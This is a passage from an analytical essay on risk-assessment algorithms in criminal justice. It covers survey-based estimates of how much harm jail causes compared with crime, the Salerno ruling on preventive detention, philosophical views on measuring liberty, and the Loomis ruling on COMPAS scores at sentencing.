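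Stevenson described the procedure in a podcast episode, the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents to the online survey first listed what would be hard about being in jail, and then what would be hard about being a crime victim. They then made a series of choices, such as whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. Anyone who chose jail got the question again with a longer stay, such as a year. Finally, respondents answered an open question about how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. The survey covered burglary, robbery and serious assault.

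The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. The answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson's summary of the results in The Appeal, reports that nearly a third of respondents said they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and another third said they or a loved one had been a crime victim. The medians in those groups were almost identical to the overall medians.

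These answers imply that *c* is 1 for a month of detention meant to prevent an aggravated assault. If the harm of jail grows in proportion to time, a month is as bad as ten robberies or thirty burglaries, so *c* is 10 for robbery and 30 for burglary. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had assumed that *c* was below 1. The formula justifies detention only for someone certain to offend when *c* is 1, and for nobody when *c* is higher.

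Shorter detention is easier to justify. Stevenson and Mayson suggest, for example, that jailing someone for two weeks could make sense if he had more than a 50 percent chance of committing a serious assault in that time, because two weeks in jail would be half as bad as an assault. They add that no existing tool can identify such people.

A 2010 validation study of COMPAS, the tool used in Eau Claire County, found that even defendants in the highest-risk group had only a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 1 ÷ 0.025 = 40 of them for a month to avert one such offence. By the median answer, a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, so the court would inflict 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

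Many cases last longer than a month. Measuring risk over the whole case gives a much higher figure but hardly changes the jail time needed to prevent each violent charge. In New Jersey, about 17 percent of released defendants with the violence flag faced a new violent charge before their cases ended. Preventing those charges would have meant jailing everyone with the flag until their cases ended. If cases took six months on average, holding 100 flagged people would mean 600 months of jail to prevent about 17 charges, or roughly 35 months per charge.

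### Testing the survey

Survey respondents don't have to serve the jail time they say they would accept. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson, Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth acknowledge that respondents may also fail to imagine jail or a crime fully, or to recall it fully if they have experienced it. Bambauer and Roth had developed the same survey method independently. People with and without experience of jail gave similar answers, which is fairly good evidence against this concern, though "experience" included having a loved one in jail, which is not the same as being there. The order of the questions probably didn't inflate the estimated harm of jail. If the opening offer of a month in jail influenced final answers, it should have pulled them up towards a month, yet the median for burglary was still a single day.

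Using medians is more open to doubt. Someone who would accept two months in jail to avoid a burglary moves the median no more than someone who would accept two days. A cost-benefit analysis normally adds up everyone's losses, so it needs an average, and a minority with a strong fear of crime could raise the average well above the median. Policymakers would want to see both the median and the average.

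The question was deliberately about the respondents themselves. Stevenson explained that if it had been about "George" in jail and "Maria" as a burglary victim, people would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about his suffering. The method draws on John Rawls's idea that fair principles are the ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society.

Two groups may still differ in what they fear. Bambauer and Roth used the method to ask how long a prison sentence people would accept to avoid various crimes, and found women more willing than men to suffer a physical attack instead of going to prison. Stevenson and Mayson had found no significant gender difference for jail. If the difference is real, it raises the awkward question of whether women should get a higher threshold. Other researchers have applied the method to police stops and arrests, involuntary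 hospitalisation and false accusations. In all these studies, many people preferred being the victim of various crimes to coercion by the state, so the strong aversion to jail is less likely to be a quirk of one questionnaire.

*Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* also leaves the worst crimes, murder, rape and domestic violence, out of its survey because the method wouldn't work for them. Asking how long someone would stay in jail to avoid being murdered is pointless, since nearly everyone would accept a lifetime. This is a serious gap, because people have these crimes in mind when they defend detention. As a rough estimate, if a murder is as bad as 50 years in jail, or 600 months, a month of detention would be worthwhile for anyone with more than a 1 in 600 chance of killing someone during that month. The COMPAS group would reach that level only if about one in every 15 of its violent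 rearrests were for a killing, which seems far too many. A man who has bought a gun and told his former wife that he will use it could easily reach it. Stevenson and Mayson accept that the circumstances of a particular case may identify someone dangerous enough to detain, but that kind of evidence comes from the case file and the hearing, and a nine-factor score would miss it.

### People outside the comparison

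Crime and jail both harm people other than the victim and the detainee. A robbery frightens the neighbours, and a jailed father leaves his children without support. Stevenson and Mayson reply that these harms arise on both sides and that counting them would not change the main result, but they did not measure them. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang 2017) lists the costs and benefits that a planner should consider and finds that the evidence on their size is incomplete. Still, the wider harm from crime would have to be far greater than the wider harm from jail to close a gap of 40 to 1.

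Some of the missing costs make detention look worse. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) warns that the pressure to plead guilty, which New Jersey's chief justice also described, may lead to innocent people being convicted on minor charges. Jail may also increase later crime. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Research roundup*, a review by an advocacy group, describes a study in which the risk of rearrest after release was 24 percent for people held for one day, 45 percent after three days and nearly 60 percent by the twelfth day. Courts may hold riskier people longer, so that pattern alone is weak evidence that jail causes crime. The review also cites a study of misdemeanour defendants in Harris County in which those detained for at least a week faced 11 percent more new misdemeanour charges within a month of their bail hearings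 than those released. If detention does cause later crime, a court should subtract those crimes from the ones detention prevents, which raises the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate" utility because it ignores long-term effects like this.

Deterrence, however, might be a reason to detain more people. If everyone arrested could expect to be released the same day, some people might be more willing to commit crimes, and a survey about the experiences of one detainee and one victim can't measure that effect. It is doubtful that a court may count this benefit, because pretrial detention is lawful only if it is not punishment, and jailing an unconvicted person to deter others is very close to punishment. Someone who cares only about consequences would still have to count deterrence, and would need an estimate of its size.

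### Whether an arrested person counts for less

Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the well-being of the person in jail. Nearly 500,000 people in the United States are in jail awaiting trial on any given day. Stevenson and Mayson think the most likely explanation is that officials give detainees' well-being less weight than that of potential victims. Sometimes the reason is prejudice, since detainees are disproportionately black, brown and poor. There are also better reasons, such as the idea that people who endanger others through their own fault should bear more of the burden of preventing harm.

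Stevenson and Mayson call this the hardest argument to dismiss. They reply mainly that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence, because if the state treats someone as less deserving because he is probably guilty, it is punishing him early. They also concede that it can seem unjust to weigh a man's liberty equally with the safety of someone he has credibly threatened, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

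Another argument for a discount is that time in jail before trial usually counts towards any later sentence, so a guilty person loses little overall. *The Trouble with Time Served* (Ferzan, 2022) objects that defendants who are acquitted or whose cases are dismissed get no benefit from this credit. The credit also hides the cost of detention from the state, which makes it easier to detain too many people.

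On the survey's figures, detaining the COMPAS group is justified only if a detainee's suffering counts for no more than one fortieth of a victim's, which few people would defend openly. But a sceptic could combine several milder assumptions, such as that people commit four violent offences for every one that leads to an arrest, that harm to the wider community doubles the harm of each crime, and that a detainee counts for half as much as a victim. Together, these reduce the ratio of harm caused to harm prevented from 40:1 to 2.5:1. Detention still does more harm than good, but another doubtful assumption could eliminate the difference. The survey provides a strong case against jailing people because of a high score alone, but it can't show that hardly anyone should be in jail before trial, because it omits the worst crimes and judges sometimes have better evidence than a score.

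If a day in jail is as bad as a burglary, weeks of jail to prevent one missed court date are very hard to justify, unless missing the date means that the trial never happens. Stevenson and Mayson did not address flight, so their survey doesn't measure how bad it is compared with time in jail. But anyone who accepts their figures even roughly should prefer the New York simulation with 41.9 percent fewer people in jail to the one with 24.7 percent less crime.

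### The case against predictive optimisation

Some critics think that even a good choice of *c* wouldn't make this method legitimate. *Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang and colleagues, describes seven flaws that apply to bail to different degrees. One is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A defendant who is likely to miss court might need only a text message the day before or a bus ticket. The detention formula compares jail only with doing nothing, which makes jail look better than it would beside these remedies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves note that supervision outside jail may be more effective and fairer.

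The results support this in fields where researchers have measured them. Liu and colleagues, who include Wang and several of her co-authors, report that a system for predicting which Wisconsin pupils would drop out of school had little or no effect. But at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. A prediction is only as useful as the help that follows it, and detained defendants get jail instead of the kind of advice the Georgia students received.

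The Public Safety Assessment and other risk scores have two further flaws. They use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and they may perform badly outside the places that supplied their data. The second flaw has also appeared in hospitals. Liu and colleagues mention a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis in outside tests while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Wang and colleagues also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict at all, as the 2.5 percent figure illustrates, and that unequal performance across groups has no purely technical fix. Their last two objections are that people have little chance to contest a prediction and that some will change their behaviour to suit the formula.

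Defenders of algorithms answer that judges have the same problems. Liu and colleagues agree that the proper comparison is with what an agency would do without the tool, which for bail means a judge's discretion. The defenders are right on several points. Judges also have to infer danger from arrests, they can't foresee social outcomes any better than a model can, and at least five of the busiest judges in New York made systematic mistakes. Judges also get worse feedback. Stevenson notes that when a released defendant commits a serious crime, the judge may read about it in the newspaper and may even lose her job, but when she jails someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody finds out. A person who learns from this one-sided feedback will probably become too cautious about release. An algorithm's developers at least know that the outcomes for jailed people are missing and can try to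 correct for it.

Mistakes are also easier to find in a published formula than in judges' decisions. Anyone with the right data can check a points table in an afternoon. Showing that a few judges underreacted to risk took five years of records, at least 5,000 cases per judge and some difficult statistics.

The comparison is weaker on the ability to contest a decision. A defendant's lawyer can tell a judge that her client missed the last court date because of a hospital stay, and the judge can take that into account, but she has no way to explain this to a formula. This is a good reason to keep the score advisory, but only where hearings give defendants a real chance to argue. A two-minute hearing before an overworked magistrate gives them little more chance than a form does.

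The fact that judges share the algorithm's flaws is a weaker defense of the algorithm than its supporters suppose. If neither a judge nor a model can identify people dangerous enough to jail, it makes sense to jail fewer people, whoever decides. If the model makes fewer mistakes than the judge, it should rank the defendants, but that doesn't justify jailing the people at the top of the list when 39 out of 40 of them would not have been rearrested for a violent crime within the month.

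## United States v. Salerno: whether liberty may be weighed against safety

The detention formula, and the survey that suggests a number for it, assume that a court may weigh one person's liberty against other people's safety. Federal courts have had clear permission to do so since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a case about two leading members of the Mafia.

Federal authorities arrested Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro in March 1986. The indictment alleged 35 acts of racketeering, including fraud, extortion and conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors asked the judge to hold both men until trial. They described Salerno as the boss of the Genovese crime family, cited conversations from a court-ordered wiretap, and offered two witnesses who would testify that he had personally taken part in two murder plots. Salerno answered with character witnesses and a doctor's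 letter about his health. Cafaro dismissed the recordings as "tough talk". The judge ordered both men held, reasoning that a crime family continues its business after its leaders are arrested and that this family's business included beatings and murder.

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 lets a judge detain a defendant before trial to protect other people. It applies only to defendants charged with certain crimes, such as violent crimes, serious drug offences and crimes punishable by life imprisonment or death, and to some repeat offenders. At a hearing, the prosecutor must prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The defendant may have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. A judge who orders detention must explain it in writing, and the defendant can appeal immediately.

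An appeals court struck the provision down. It accepted that a court may jail someone who would flee or threaten witnesses, but held that criminal law makes people answer for what they have done, not what they might do. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three.

### Regulation or punishment

American courts may not punish anyone before conviction, so pretrial detention could be constitutional only if it was not punishment. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had meant to punish and, if not, whether detention was excessive for its other purpose. He found that Congress wanted to prevent crimes by people on release, and that the hearing, the limited list of charges and the deadlines for trial kept detention proportionate to that aim. He therefore concluded that detention under the Act was regulation rather than punishment. Detainees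 are still held in jail, although the Act requires that they be housed separately from convicted prisoners where practicable.

Salerno and Cafaro also argued that the Constitution forbids pretrial detention for dangerousness, whatever the government's interest. Rehnquist replied that the Court had already let governments confine several groups of people without a conviction: enemy aliens in wartime, immigrants awaiting deportation, dangerous people with mental illness, juveniles after arrest, and defendants likely to flee. He concluded that society's interest in safety can outweigh a person's interest in liberty, but he did not explain how to weigh one against the other. He also repeated an earlier remark that there is "nothing inherently unattainable about a prediction of future criminal conduct", but gave no figures on how often such predictions come true.

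The ruling leaves a good deal open, including whether a group's rearrest rate counts as "an identified and articulable threat" from one of its members. The Court approved jail for someone who presents such a threat, and the evidence concerned the two men in particular. They had also attacked the Act as a whole, so they could win only by showing that no detention under it would ever be valid. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), points out that New Jersey's new system authorised detention on the tool's recommendation alone.

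### The dissents

Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the word "regulation" could excuse almost anything. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, much of it at night, and imposing a dusk-to-dawn curfew on everyone without a job. By the majority's reasoning the curfew would be lawful, because Congress doesn't mean to punish the unemployed and preventing violence is a legitimate goal. Marshall's imaginary law works like a very crude risk tool, since it restricts people for having a recorded trait that goes along with crime. The majority could fairly answer that a curfew on millions of people would be excessive, but then its lawfulness would depend mostly on how tightly the measure is limited and very little on whether it is called punishment.

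Marshall's other argument was that if a court jails a defendant as dangerous and a jury then acquits him, the state must release him, even if the evidence that he is dangerous hasn't changed. Yet the law presumes him just as innocent before the trial as after it. Marshall concluded that the majority had turned the indictment, which is only an accusation, into evidence that a person will commit some other crime. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed in a separate dissent. He was willing to consider brief emergency detention of someone virtually certain to kill, but thought that evidence of such a danger should be enough with or without a criminal charge.

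Marshall also told the Court that Salerno had received a 100-year sentence in another case. Cafaro had secretly become an informant, and the government had agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The danger that had justified jailing him seemed to disappear once he was useful to the government. This is a single case, and an informant may be less dangerous than a loyal gangster, but it shows how a prosecutor can use a prediction of danger to bargain with a defendant.

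### Measuring freedom

Anyone who wants to optimise freedom has to measure how much of it a person has. Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, interviewed the philosopher Ian Carter, whose book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) was the first long treatment of this problem. People often say that one country is freer than another, or that a government should increase freedom. Carter thinks such statements make sense because freedom is valuable as such, in addition to the value of the particular things it lets someone do. If he is right, the amount of freedom a person has must depend on how much action other people leave physically open to her, not on how worthwhile her options are. A scale that gives extra weight to worthwhile options measures something else, such as well-being.

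Threats seem hard for a physical measure of freedom to capture, because a law against going out at night doesn't stop anyone from opening the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains Carter's solution of counting combinations of actions. A man under curfew can go out at midnight, and he can go to work in the morning. If the police would jail him for going out, he can't do both, so the curfew reduces his overall freedom even if he obeys it.

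Charles Taylor argued in 1979 that freedom cannot be measured by counting restricted acts. His essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* compares Britain with Albania, whose communist government had abolished religion. Albania had few traffic lights, while British drivers had to stop at them several times a day. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, but nearly all of them had to deal with traffic. A count of restricted acts might therefore rank Albania as the freer country, which Taylor thought absurd. He concluded that people judge a freedom by the importance of the purposes it serves.

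Doyle (2020), in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, replies that Taylor miscounted. Control over religion can reach into clothing, schooling, work, art and speech at every hour of the day. Doyle adds that if people had to wait for a green light before each step, Taylor would beg to give up his religious freedom to be rid of the lights. This answers Taylor's example well, but it doesn't show that quantity explains every case. A ban on a short deathbed prayer would remove hardly any actions, but believers might still consider it a terrible loss. Philosophers also disagree about how to separate one action from another, whether variety should count, and how to compare a locked door with a threat.

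The disagreement between Carter and Taylor matters little for jail. A cell removes most of what a person could do, including most of what he cares about, so both would count it as a huge loss. Their disagreement matters more for milder restraints. An order to stay away from one address removes very few actions, but it may keep a father from his children. Anyone designing a program to sort conditions of release by how restrictive they are would have to choose between the two views.

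Stevenson and Mayson's survey avoids the problem because it measures how bad people expect jail to be, not freedom in Carter's sense. If prisoners became used to jail, that figure would fall, yet they would be just as unfree. Other philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls in his later work, deny that liberty is a quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat talk of "equal liberty" as shorthand for a list of specific liberties that everyone should have. On their view, an algorithm could minimise the days people spend in jail, but nobody should call this maximising freedom.

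### Trading one person's liberty for another's safety

Even a perfect measure of freedom wouldn't show that a state may maximize people's total freedom. Carter doesn't think it may. He told Costella that each person has a right to equal freedom. Because people could be equal with very little freedom, he would add a principle about how much they have. The strongest combination is the greatest freedom that everyone can have equally. Under that principle, a state has no reason to reduce one person's freedom just because the total would rise.

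Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument against such totals in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A government that tried to keep the number of rights violations as low as possible would jail one innocent woman if that prevented three assaults. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". He thought rights are instead side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to her, whatever happens elsewhere. The people who commit the assaults are responsible for them, and preventing them doesn't entitle the state to wrong her.

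Nozick argued that it can be rational to care about rights violations and yet refuse to commit one to prevent more, because people lead separate lives. A patient who accepts a painful operation for the sake of her later health gets the benefit herself, but a woman jailed for the sake of three strangers gets nothing, and there is no larger being whose gain makes up for her loss. Nozick left open whether the constraint against violating rights would still hold when keeping it would allow a catastrophe.

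A dangerous man differs from a bystander, and most people accept force against an attacker, but preventive detention confines him before he has attacked. Nozick also discussed this case, and held that a public that confines people for its own protection must compensate them for what they lose. He suggested that adequate compensation might require a guarded resort with beaches and tennis courts. He meant this to show defenders of preventive restraint what they should be willing to pay for, not to propose a policy. Mayson similarly asks what would happen if states had to compensate every pretrial detainee.

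Rawls's priority of liberty is often cited on the same side, but it permits more. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a state may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty, never for wealth or efficiency. This rules out jailing people because jail costs less than supervising them, but it doesn't clearly rule out jailing someone to prevent an assault. Rawls came to list freedom from physical assault among the basic liberties, next to freedom from arbitrary arrest. He added that an unequal liberty must be acceptable to those who have less of it, which is a demanding test for a detention system.

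Dworkin described rights as trumps, which override ordinary arguments about the general good, though a competing right or an emergency may outweigh them. He applied this to prediction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he wrote that jailing a person on a judgement about a class is unjust, however accurate the judgement, because it denies him equal respect as an individual. If that is right, better data can't make it just to jail someone on the basis of a risk score.

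One reply is that every forecast relies on generalizations about classes of people. A judge who jails a man for threatening his former wife assumes that men who make such threats tend to carry them out. A defender of Dworkin could answer that the threat is the man's own act, which he can explain, deny or take back, whereas he cannot change his age at arrest, one of the nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment. The objection therefore seems weakest where the input is a recent choice by the person himself.

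### Jailing a responsible adult on a forecast

In 1970 the law professor Laurence Tribe attacked a preventive detention proposal from John Mitchell's time as President Nixon's attorney general. His practical objections, as Mayson recounts them, were that nobody could confidently predict which defendants would offend, and that the proposal relied on broad categories of offence and criminal record. Stevenson and Mayson also cite him for the principle that a state may never lock up a responsible person solely to prevent a future crime. A responsible person can still decide not to commit the crime, and jailing her in advance treats that decision as already made.

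The practical objection has weakened somewhat since 1970, but less than the phrase "high risk" suggests. Mayson collected results from validation studies for the group that each tool rated as highest risk. In the federal tool's group, 10 percent were rearrested for any crime during the pretrial period. In the Public Safety Assessment's group, 23 percent were rearrested for any crime and 8.6 percent for a violent one over a period of up to six months. The figure for a Colorado tool was 42 percent over up to a year, but it included new traffic and municipal cases.

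Mayson asks whether the level of risk that justifies detention, if any does, should be different for people facing a charge. Suppose a state installed a risk tool at the office where people renew their driving licences. The tool searched criminal records and sent visitors to short-term detention if they had at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would be outraged. Yet defendants whom Florida's pretrial tool classified as high risk had about the same chance of rearrest. Detaining the defendants but not the visitors therefore needs a justification.

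The charge may be good evidence of danger, but the score already includes it, and Mayson compares people of equal risk. Courts have special power over defendants who might flee or frighten witnesses because trials have to work. They can hold a reluctant witness, who is accused of no crime, for the same reason. It doesn't follow that defendants have a weaker right to liberty when the court fears they will commit an unrelated crime.

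Some philosophers argue that wrongdoers forfeit their protection against preventive restraint, or that they owe their neighbours some reassurance. Applying either argument to defendants whose guilt is only probable conflicts with the presumption of innocence, and Mayson points out that fewer than 70 percent of felony arrests lead to a conviction.

The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan argue that the state shares the blame if it releases a dangerous man from custody and he hurts someone. Mayson responds with the example of a nurse who is quarantined after treating Ebola patients and commits a domestic assault a week after her release. Nobody would blame the health authorities for letting her out, because they had no right to keep her any longer. Blaming a court for releasing a defendant therefore assumes that it had a right to hold him, which is the point in dispute.

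Mayson also estimates how many defendants fit the argument that the guilty lose nothing by being jailed before trial because that time counts towards their sentence. About a quarter of criminal cases are felonies, and about a quarter of felony defendants go to prison, so the argument applies to around 6 percent of all defendants, and a court can't tell in advance which ones.

She is more drawn to the idea that an arrest alerts the state to a dangerous person, so the state doesn't have to look for him. This is convincing for a gangster recorded on a wiretap but less so for a risk score, because a tool that runs on official records can search for people who weren't arrested this year almost as easily as for those who were, and an arrest adds less as such tools improve.

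Her argument is compatible with correcting the inconsistency in either direction. A government could stop jailing defendants at a 16 percent risk or start jailing the people at the licence office. Readers who find the second option monstrous have a reason to choose the first.

### Quarantine, standards and judges who don't count

Anyone who rejects all preventive detention has to account for how much of it liberal democracies already practise. Stevenson and Mayson mention quarantine, immigration detention, the confinement of dangerous people with mental illness, and the sequestration of juries, and they doubt that a government could function without such powers. Quarantine shows that a state may confine people who have done nothing wrong, but not that it may confine them because of what they might choose to do. An infected traveller can spread a disease without meaning to, whereas a defendant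 has to decide to commit a robbery. Confinement for mental illness usually rests on a similar difference, since courts look for serious difficulty in controlling one's behaviour. Rehnquist's list therefore gives the least support for detaining ordinary competent adults, who make up most of a jail's population.

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, accepts that states will detain people they consider dangerous and wants states to specify when they will do so. As Mayson quotes him, the danger should be "roughly proportionate to the proposed government intervention". A small chance of a missed hearing might justify a reminder, and a larger danger might justify an ankle monitor, but only a grave danger might justify jail. Mayson also notes his suggestion that preventive detention should be reserved for people whom the threat of punishment can't deter. Either standard would give a defendant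 something definite to contest.

A judge who jails some defendants for danger and releases others is drawing a line, even if she dislikes such numbers. Stevenson and Mayson warn that an unexamined line can conceal a judgement about whose life matters. A judge who never jails anyone for danger also accepts some crimes she could have prevented, but she does so openly and for a reason that applies to everyone.

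Stating the risk as a number doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. Mayson cites an experiment in which most participants thought a 26 percent risk of violence justified confining a mentally ill person. When the researchers described the same risk as a 74 percent chance of no violence, most thought it did not justify confinement. A court that uses scores should at least show judges both figures, but a legislature protects defendants from this effect better by fixing the threshold in advance.

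### Optimising with and without a limit

A court can weigh liberty against safety in every case, or only in categories of cases fixed by law. Suppose that 100 people come before a court in a week and that the law allows detention hearings only for the ten charged with serious violence. An algorithm without this limit ranks all 100 and recommends jail for the five with the highest risk scores, including two shoplifters with long records. With the limit, the shoplifters are released whatever their scores, and the court considers detention only for the ten. Anyone who supports the limit has to accept that it makes the city slightly less safe than the unlimited ranking would.

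The Supreme Court approved detention within a boundary of this type, made up of charges, deadlines and a hearing. It enforced the boundary in 1992, when it refused to let Louisiana keep holding a man who had been found not guilty by reason of insanity and was no longer mentally ill. Mayson notes that the Court contrasted his indefinite confinement with the strict time limits in Salerno's case. But a side constraint is supposed to stay fixed, and legislators set this boundary by weighing safety against liberty and can move it after a year of high crime.

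The positions leave very different amounts of work for an algorithm.

| Position | May a court jail someone for predicted danger? | What an algorithm may do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising without a limit | Yes, anyone above the threshold, charged or not | Rank everyone and, in principle, decide |
| The U.S. Supreme Court's majority | Yes, for listed charges and after a full hearing | Give the judge a forecast as evidence, but not replace the hearing or the written reasons |
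| Mayson's equal standard | Only at a risk that would justify jailing anyone else | Advise, using a threshold that the state would also apply at the licence office |
| Dworkin's respect for individuals | Not on statistics about a group | Organise the file and point out cases for release, but supply no reason for jail |
| Marshall's dissent | No, only to protect the trial itself | Estimate the risk of flight, send reminders and direct people to help |

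Marshall admitted that honouring the presumption of innocence sometimes means accepting "substantial social costs". Their size depends on the evidence a court has. If it has only a score, they are small, and by the survey's arithmetic an optimiser would release nearly all the same people as a defender of side constraints. The two would really disagree about defendants like Salerno, who had wiretaps and witnesses against him, because the social costs of releasing them are much higher.

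## State v. Loomis: risk scores as advice to a judge

The argument about forecasts changes after a conviction because the law no longer presumes the defendant innocent, the state may punish him for what he did, and judges have long considered public safety when choosing a sentence. The remaining dispute is over how judges may use a risk score in that choice. The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS, the commercial tool that Eau Claire County also used.

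### How the score reached the judge

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a gun as a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. In return, the prosecutors dropped the other three, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

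The judge ordered a background report on Loomis that included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS draws on a person's criminal file and an interview. It scores three risks from 1 to 10: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

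The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were a factor in choosing the right sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, where the maximum was seventeen and a half years.

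### Three objections

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, claiming that the score had violated his right to due process. He argued first that defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that his report listed 21 questions and answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him (twelve), and that he could correct any mistakes. He had also seen the same scores as the judge and could argue that they were wrong.

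Checking the inputs is useful, but it leaves out much of what a defendant might want to dispute. Loomis couldn't find out whether ten arrests would have produced a lower score than twelve, or whether the formula gave too much weight to old arrests. By contrast, an Illinois prisoner in the 1930s who had Burgess's table could have worked out exactly how much the label "ne'er-do-well" affected his score.

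Loomis's second objection was that a score describes a group, whereas a sentence must fit the individual. Northpointe acknowledged in its own guide that the scores describe groups. Wisconsin's corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision, who will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The justices accepted that a sentence determined by such a score might be unlawful, but thought a score could help a judge fit the sentence to the person if it was one factor among several. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases, and the justices expected judges to exercise the same discretion.

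Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the formula was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how it did so. Loomis thought that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with others of the same sex. The justices found either use acceptable, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both. They did not decide whether using sex would violate the right to equal protection, since Loomis hadn't raised that claim, which might have been stronger. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that set different ages for men and women to buy weak beer, although the state had statistics to support the difference.

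### Permitted uses and written warnings

The justices allowed COMPAS at sentencing, with limits. A judge may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. She may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. She must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

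These rules are hard to apply together. Suppose two burglars would otherwise both go to prison, but the judge sends one to a treatment programme because of his low score. If the other burglar differs only in having a high score, the score is the reason he goes to prison and the first man doesn't. The rules are consistent only if the judge first decides on prison without looking at the score and then uses it only to show leniency. Loomis's judge had cited a high score as a reason to refuse probation.

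Every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment also had to state these limits and give the judge five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the tool weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
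- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant checking and updating as populations change.
- Northpointe developed the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings are accurate, but a judge can't do much with them. A judge who reads the third one before sentencing a black defendant with a score of 8 can't tell from it whether a fairer score would be 7 or 4. If she guesses and lowers the score, she is adjusting a sentence by race without any evidence of how large the adjustment should be.

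The warning about race came from a dispute that had begun seven weeks earlier, in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It reported that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed this and argued that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. A flag is right 60 percent of the time in both groups, and the tool finds 60 percent of the reoffenders in both. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40 percent), and only 8 of the 80 in the second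 (10 percent). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can make all three rates equal across the groups, so someone has to choose which kind of equality matters most. The recorded rates of reoffending may also be misleading, because police may be quicker to arrest members of one group than another for the same conduct.

### Would the sentence have been the same?

When Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. He had used the scores to confirm what he already thought. The Supreme Court accepted this, concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight, and upheld the sentence.

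Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the justices had repeatedly asked at the hearing how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. The court "needed all the help it could get," she wrote, yet it refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

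The ruling depends on the premise that a judge who has seen a score still decides independently. Louisiana's parole law is different because a score can prevent a hearing. The ruling also assumes that the judge can tell afterwards how much the score influenced him, which is doubtful. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how judges decide and how they use risk tools. In a 1975 study, judges said that they weighed many factors when they set bail, but they seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Experiments have also found anchoring in judges, meaning that their estimates shift towards a number they have just seen.

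The trial judge may, then, have been sincere but mistaken about what had influenced him. There is little point in giving judges scores that never change a sentence, but if scores sometimes do, a judge's assurance that one didn't is a weak safeguard. Finding out whether scores affect sentences requires comparing many cases in which judges saw a score with many similar cases in which they didn't.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

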